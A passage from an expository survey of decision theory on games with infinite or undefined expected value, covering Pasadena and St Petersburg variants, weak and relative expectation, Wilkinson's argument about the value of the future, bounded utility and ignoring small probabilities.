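| Pasadena or not playing | Pasadena by ln 2 | no verdict |
| Petrograd or St Petersburg, same coin | no verdict | Petrograd by 1 |
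| Leningradskij or Leningrad | no verdict | no verdict |

Weak expectation fails on Petrograd because the averages of both games grow without limit. Vallentyne and Lauwers combine the two rules. They subtract the second option's payoff from the first's in each state and treat the result as a gamble. If this gamble has a weak expectation of k, the first option is k units better than the second.

This reproduces every verdict in the table. If not playing is assumed to be worth zero, it also yields Easwaran's value of ln 2 for a single Pasadena game. It also settles cases that neither rule can settle alone. One is a game that adds the Pasadena payoffs to the St Petersburg prizes, toss by toss, and so pays 4, 2, 10⅔, 12 and so on. Its average grows without limit, as St Petersburg's does, and its relative expectation over St Petersburg is the undefined Pasadena sum. On the combined rule it is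 better than St Petersburg by ln 2, so a person should pay up to that much to exchange St Petersburg for it.

When the long-run average has no single limit, Vallentyne and Lauwers allow a range of values. They take payoffs as large as Pasadena's and arrange the signs so that the running total swings forever between 0 and 1. They value this game at no less than 0 and no more than 1. That range is enough to refuse the game at a price of 2, but not to decide whether to play at a price of one half.

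The doubts about Easwaran's step from many plays to one also apply to the combined rule. Of the two collaborators, Vallentyne finds the weak expectation principle compelling, while Lauwers finds it compelling for single-stage lotteries but not for compound ones.

They also accept the surprising consequence that two St Petersburg games that pay out in different but equally probable states are incomparable rather than equally good, because the average difference between them has no limit in either direction. Adding one unit to every prize in one game doesn't change this. Meacham considers it close to a truism that options with the same chances of the same utilities are either both permissible or both impermissible, and he sees preserving this principle as an advantage of his own theory.

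Vallentyne and Lauwers call the Leningrad options incomparable too, but they seem to be mistaken about their own rule. William Feller showed that the average prize over n plays of St Petersburg is almost certain to be close, in proportion, to log₂ n (about 20 for a million plays). Leningradskij gives the bonus in a quarter of plays and Leningrad in an eighth, so over many plays the average difference is close to one eighth of log₂ n. This difference grows without limit, which is what Vallentyne and Lauwers mean by an infinite weak expectation. The combined rule therefore ranks Leningradskij higher, as most people would.

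### Later extensions

Bartha tried a different way of comparing games with infinite or undefined expectations. His relative utility theory places one option on a scale set by two others. Petrograd, for example, lies halfway between St Petersburg and a game that pays two units more than St Petersburg in every state, because a fair coin toss between those two games is as good as Petrograd. Colyvan and Hájek replied to Bartha in the same issue of *Mind*, with the joint paper that found gaps in both his theory and Colyvan's. They had argued against each other in that journal ten years earlier.

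Meacham reports one gap in Colyvan's rule. Suppose the choice is between $5 if a coin lands heads and $6 if a die lands on an even number. The bets depend on different events, so they seem to have no common states in which to compare payoffs. Colyvan and Hájek suggest matching events of equal probability, heads with even and tails with odd. Meacham objects that this fails if the probabilities differ even slightly. He instead orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and subtracts payoffs at the same cumulative probability, which restores Altadena's advantage of 1 when the games use different coins. McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, amends Colyvan and Hájek's version in another way.

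Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) has since supported the value ln 2 with axioms instead of long-run averages. It adds two symmetry principles to a largely orthodox set of axioms. Shifting or stretching the utility of every outcome in the same way must preserve the ranking of gambles, and turning all gains into losses and losses into gains must reverse it. From these axioms, Goodsell derives a value of exactly ln 2 for the Pasadena game, along with the verdicts of relative expectation theory.

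The principles even give a value, V, to Baker's Alternating St Petersburg game, in which the player wins 2, loses 4, wins 8, and so on, although no order of adding the terms of its expectation gives a finite sum. Half the time the game pays 2 at once. Otherwise the player faces the same game with every payoff doubled and its sign reversed, which by symmetry is worth −2V. So V = ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2V) = 1 − V, and V is one half.

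Hájek and Nover hoped for this sort of addition in 2006, since it would settle whether to play. Colyvan could resist it by denying that any two gambles are comparable, an assumption that Goodsell takes from the orthodox theory and that Vallentyne and Lauwers reject. Goodsell also assumes Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a given chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, when both come with the same alternative.

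In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) gives a reason to doubt that Independence always holds. He shows that the proposed extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even when the right ranking seems obvious. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that many of them also fail for choices people actually face. His own extension, Invariant Value Theory, ranks the problem cases but violates Independence. He defends this by proving that any theory that always satisfies Independence must give up several other conditions, which as a group look no less plausible.

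## What undefined expected values mean when stakes have no upper limit

The choice between these rules would matter less if nobody could ever be offered a game like Pasadena. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game on these grounds in 1983, calling anyone who offers it "a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this line and replies that the bank needs no infinite reserve, because every prize is finite and the bank could raise the money once the coin has landed. This reply works less well for Pasadena, because the player would also have to be able to cover any loss.

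### Why a tiny chance is enough

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson gave a stronger answer in 2012, arguing that an option has no expected utility if it has any probability above zero of leading to a Pasadena game. The encyclopedia and Wilkinson both report their argument.

Suppose an evening walk has a one-in-a-trillion chance, p, of leading to a Pasadena game, and is otherwise worth 3 units. The game's gains add p × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...) to the walk's expected utility, and its losses subtract p × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ...). Both sums are infinite, even after multiplying by a trillionth. The walk's other possible outcomes can't make either total finite, so its expected utility is undefined. Staying at home presumably carries some tiny chance of the game too, in which case expected utility alone doesn't make the walk better than, worse than or as good as staying at home.

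A chance of a St Petersburg game instead makes an option's expected utility infinite. An option with a one-in-a-trillion chance of the game therefore ties with one that has an even chance. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) breaks such ties with hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitesimal numbers to the ordinary ones. It gives the St Petersburg game a particular infinite value, and a chance p of the game p times that value. Russell and Isaacs argue that the game has no fair value, so they reject any such number, hyperreal or otherwise.

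The two rules from 2008 limit how far undefined values spread to other options. A chance p of a Pasadena game adds p ln 2 to an option's weak expectation, so the walk is worth very slightly less than 3. Relative expectation can compare two options that carry the same chance of the same game, but not two that carry different chances.

Hájek and Smithson's own solution is to let the probability of the game be indeterminate, ranging from zero to some positive value. The positive upper end keeps the person open-minded about the game. She can act by using the lower end, zero, but only if she ignores the rest of the range, because any positive probability leaves her options without an expected utility.

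### Wilkinson's argument about the future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that this problem may arise all the time in moral choices. He starts from three claims that various philosophers accept. Impartiality is the claim that the moral value of a life does not depend in itself on when or where it occurs. According to Additivity, one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the lives in it is at least as great. Expected value theory ranks risky options by their probability-weighted total of moral value. Some philosophers use these claims to defend longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that do most for the far future.

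If the total value of the future has no expected value, the three claims imply that no option anyone ever faces is better than any other. They don't even imply that an option is as good as an exact copy of itself. Unlike Pascal's Wager, the argument doesn't require infinitely good or bad outcomes.

Wilkinson gives two arguments that people really are in this position. One is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game with moral stakes, tossing a coin and causing an event whose value depends on the result. So little is known about the far future that assigning this a probability of zero seems overconfident, and by contagion any probability above zero is enough to make expected values undefined.

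He is not convinced by this argument himself. People may know that nobody will ever play the game, perhaps because it would break a physical law, and on some theories of evidence, anything a person knows to be false has probability zero for them. He also points out that someone can be open-minded about outcomes without being open-minded about every probability distribution over them. For example, if the chance that the future's value exceeds 2^n is 1/4^n, then there is no upper limit on how valuable the future could be, but its expected value is finite.

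Wilkinson finds his other argument more compelling. It concerns what happens after a time t, perhaps 1,000 or a billion years away, beyond which our evidence gives no specific predictions. If life survives until then, it may have spread into clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can reach the others. Each year, a cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding a new one, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. The size of the total value is roughly proportional to the total number of years the clusters last. An average year in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad, by the same amount.

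As a simpler substitute for the distribution this produces, Wilkinson uses what he calls the Aquila game. The probability density of each possible value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. Very large totals are unlikely, but not unlikely enough. Making a total four times as large only halves the chance of exceeding it, so each step of this kind doubles the contribution to the expected value. The gains and the losses are therefore both infinite. The distribution is symmetric about zero, but its expected value is undefined, not zero.

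The cluster model leads to this distribution only if clusters reproduce and die out at exactly the same rate, although Wilkinson claims more. If they die out faster than they reproduce, the expected total is finite. If they reproduce faster, there is a positive probability that they never all die out, which produces the infinite totals that Wilkinson sets aside. The remaining finite totals have a finite expected value.

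The argument can still work if the rates are uncertain. Starting from one cluster, the expected number of cluster-years is 1 divided by the gap between the death rate and the reproduction rate, so a gap of 0.01 per year gives 100 and a gap of 0.001 gives 1,000. Suppose the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01. Gaps from 0.0001 to 0.001 are then a tenth as probable as gaps from 0.001 to 0.01 but give totals ten times as large, so both ranges contribute the same amount to the expected number. Each further tenfold step down adds that amount again, so the expected number of cluster-years is infinite, much as the expected payoff is in the St Petersburg game. If those years are equally likely to be good or bad, their expected value is undefined.

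Wilkinson answers several doubts about the model. Endless growth may be impossible, and some disasters might destroy every cluster at once, but his argument needs only some probability that neither is true. If future lives are more likely to be good than bad, the distribution becomes lopsided and still has no expected value. He calls this version the Skewed Aquila game. A critic can still reject an earlier step, the claim that we must give this particular kind of distribution a positive probability. It is hard to deny that life might survive until t, but accepting that does not commit anyone to the claim.

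### Which rules can compare real options?

Wilkinson tests the proposed extensions of expected value theory on five simplified choices about the future. Weak expectation fails on all five, because the Aquila game has no weak expectation. The average of many plays is more spread out than a single play, by a factor roughly equal to the number of plays, though Wilkinson describes the two as equally spread out.

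Relative expectation does better if we order each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting. Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, begins with the same ordering. It excludes the worst outcomes and the best outcomes, each group having a total probability of ε, then takes the expected value of the rest and finds the limit as ε shrinks to zero. For the Aquila game, this limit is zero. An extended version applies the same procedure to the differences between two options.

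| Choice | Relative expectation | Extended invariant value |
|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals with the same effects on the future | equally good | equally good |
| Save a child's life now, or do nothing | save the life | save the life |
| Campaign to make future lives more likely to be good, or don't | campaign | campaign |
| Reduce the risk of extinction, or don't | no verdict | reduce it if the future is skewed towards good |
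| Options that differ in several of these ways at once | no verdict | a verdict |

Wilkinson defends ignoring equal shares of the worst and best results on the ground that only this choice gives the value v to every distribution symmetric about v. The choice matters far more for the Aquila game than for the Pasadena game. In the Pasadena game, ignoring half as large a share of the best results as of the worst still gives a limit of ln 2, because the change brings in only about one more toss and late tosses contribute very little. In an Aquila game with b = 1, ignoring the worst one in a million results and the best one in two million gives a value of about 171,000 instead of zero, and this value grows without limit as both shares shrink.

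The extended theory also implies that, if the future is skewed towards good, any increase in the probability of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. As ε shrinks, the calculated advantage of the increase grows without limit, while that of the finite benefit stays the same. Wilkinson calls this result surprising and counterintuitive, but he suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid it. In support, he cites Hájek and Nover's 2006 reply, which defends paying any finite price for a St Petersburg game. His theory restores comparisons between options, but anyone who follows it should let a million people die today if that even slightly improves the odds of a good far future.

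### Limits on utility

The problem does not arise if utility is bounded. The Pasadena game as Nover and Hájek define it could not exist, because its payoffs in utility have no limit. A version with payoffs in dollars could exist, and its expected utility would be finite. Contagion would also stop, because if every outcome has a utility between −100 and 100, adding a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing any game changes an option's expected utility by at most 200 trillionths.

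Wilkinson discusses a milder remedy, a utility function that flattens out for extreme values but has no limit. His example, the square root, is not flat enough for the Aquila game. The chance that the square root of the result's size exceeds x falls only as fast as 1/x, so the expected utility is still undefined. A cube root would work. But for any unlimited function, larger payoffs can make the expected utility undefined again, just as larger prizes defeat Cramer's answer to the St Petersburg puzzle.

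Sprenger and Heesen defend an upper limit on utility, partly because they think people with unbounded utility would make terrible trades. Such a person would give up a long and happy life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of something sufficiently better, even though she would otherwise lose everything she values.

They also prove a theorem about players whose utility for money is continuous, always increasing and bounded. Each player prices the average payoff of n Pasadena games at the sure sum whose utility for her equals the expected utility of that average. As n grows, all these prices approach ln 2 dollars. This is because the average becomes almost certain to be close to ln 2, and bounded utility limits the effect of the exceptions. If utilities lie between −100 and 100 and the exceptions have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, they can change the expected utility by at most 0.02.

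The exceptions take a very long time to become that rare. The chance that at least one of n plays wins or loses more than n dollars falls only about as fast as 1/log₂ n. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the number of games played would need to have about 3,000 digits.

Two players whose utilities have different limits need not agree on the value of a single game. Suppose one player's utility changes in proportion to money between a loss of $10 and a gain of $1,000, and hardly changes beyond those points. One game is worth about $1.04 to her. To a player whose limits are a loss of $1,000 and a gain of $10, it is worth about $0.33. At a price of 70 cents, only the first should play. Sprenger and Heesen find such disagreement reasonable, since the value of one game depends heavily on how a person values enormous gains and losses. They admit that bounded utility may seem to trivialise the paradox,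 but doubt that a consistent account of rational choice in such games is possible without a limit.

A limit on moral value is harder to accept than a limit on what money can do for one person. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explains that such a limit would make moral choices depend strangely on distant parts of the universe. If distant civilisations had already brought the total value close to the limit, saving a thousand lives on Earth would add almost nothing. If the rest of the universe were empty, saving them could add a great deal. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has some implausible consequence. It must recommend giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain, permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

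### Ignoring small probabilities

Smith's principle of rationally negligible probabilities lets a person ignore the one-in-a-trillion chance of a Pasadena game when she decides about her walk. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Smith argues that a norm can't require infinite precision. Decision theory already requires people to ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, and a norm with an exact number should allow some tolerance around it. The threshold for ignoring a probability may differ between decisions, because with a fixed threshold a person facing half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers could ignore them all.

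Hájek (2014) criticises this proposal to ignore small probabilities as revisionist in *Unexpected Expectations*, where he also discusses tolerance in practical norms and idealisation in decision theory. Tolerance suits a person who has to estimate probabilities or decide in a hurry. The Pasadena player is not in a hurry, and she knows from the rules that the probability of the first heads landing on toss n is exactly 1/2^n. The principle also permits her to ignore small probabilities but does not require it, so if she counts every outcome, she still has no expected utility to guide her.

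The encyclopedia uses a shuffled pack of cards to illustrate a further difficulty with ignoring improbable outcomes. Each order of the 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of them is certain to come up, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore them all. In the Aquila game, every exact total has a probability of zero. A person would have to group the totals into ranges before applying a threshold, and her answer would depend on how she grouped them.

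Yoaav Isaacs replied to Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). According to the encyclopedia, he showed that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency condition Smith also accepts, sometimes leads a person to take arbitrarily much risk for arbitrarily little reward. In the Pasadena game, for example, someone who ignores everything after toss 10, and keeps that threshold, would accept one cent to have every later loss multiplied by a trillion, even though the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 3,000.

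### McCutcheon's anthropic argument

McCutcheon tries to limit the value of these games without ruling out that someone might run one honestly. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* assumes that there is a limit to how much utility can accrue in a fixed amount of time, and that one gives some positive probability to the theory that the expected utilities of all possible gambles lie within a common bound.

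The second assumption would not normally help, because a person who is 99% sure of that theory still has a 1% chance of living in a world without the bound. By contagion, that chance leaves her expected utility undefined. McCutcheon therefore adds the physicist Brandon Carter's form of anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that one's evidence comes from being an observer in a particular situation. McCutcheon concludes that games said to have no expected value do have one, which lies between a lower and an upper limit.

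The limit on utility over time presumably matters because it ties large payoffs to long lives. At no more than one unit an hour, the prize for heads first on toss 51 would take about 5 billion years to enjoy. A player who has just heard the offer would be extremely early in such a life, and anthropic reasoning can treat this as evidence that no such life lies ahead. Similar reasoning supports the doomsday argument, which says that humanity probably won't last vastly longer than it already has. Many philosophers reject that argument, and they may distrust McCutcheon's limits for the same reason. Even a player who accepts the limits can tell whether to play only if both are positive or both are negative.
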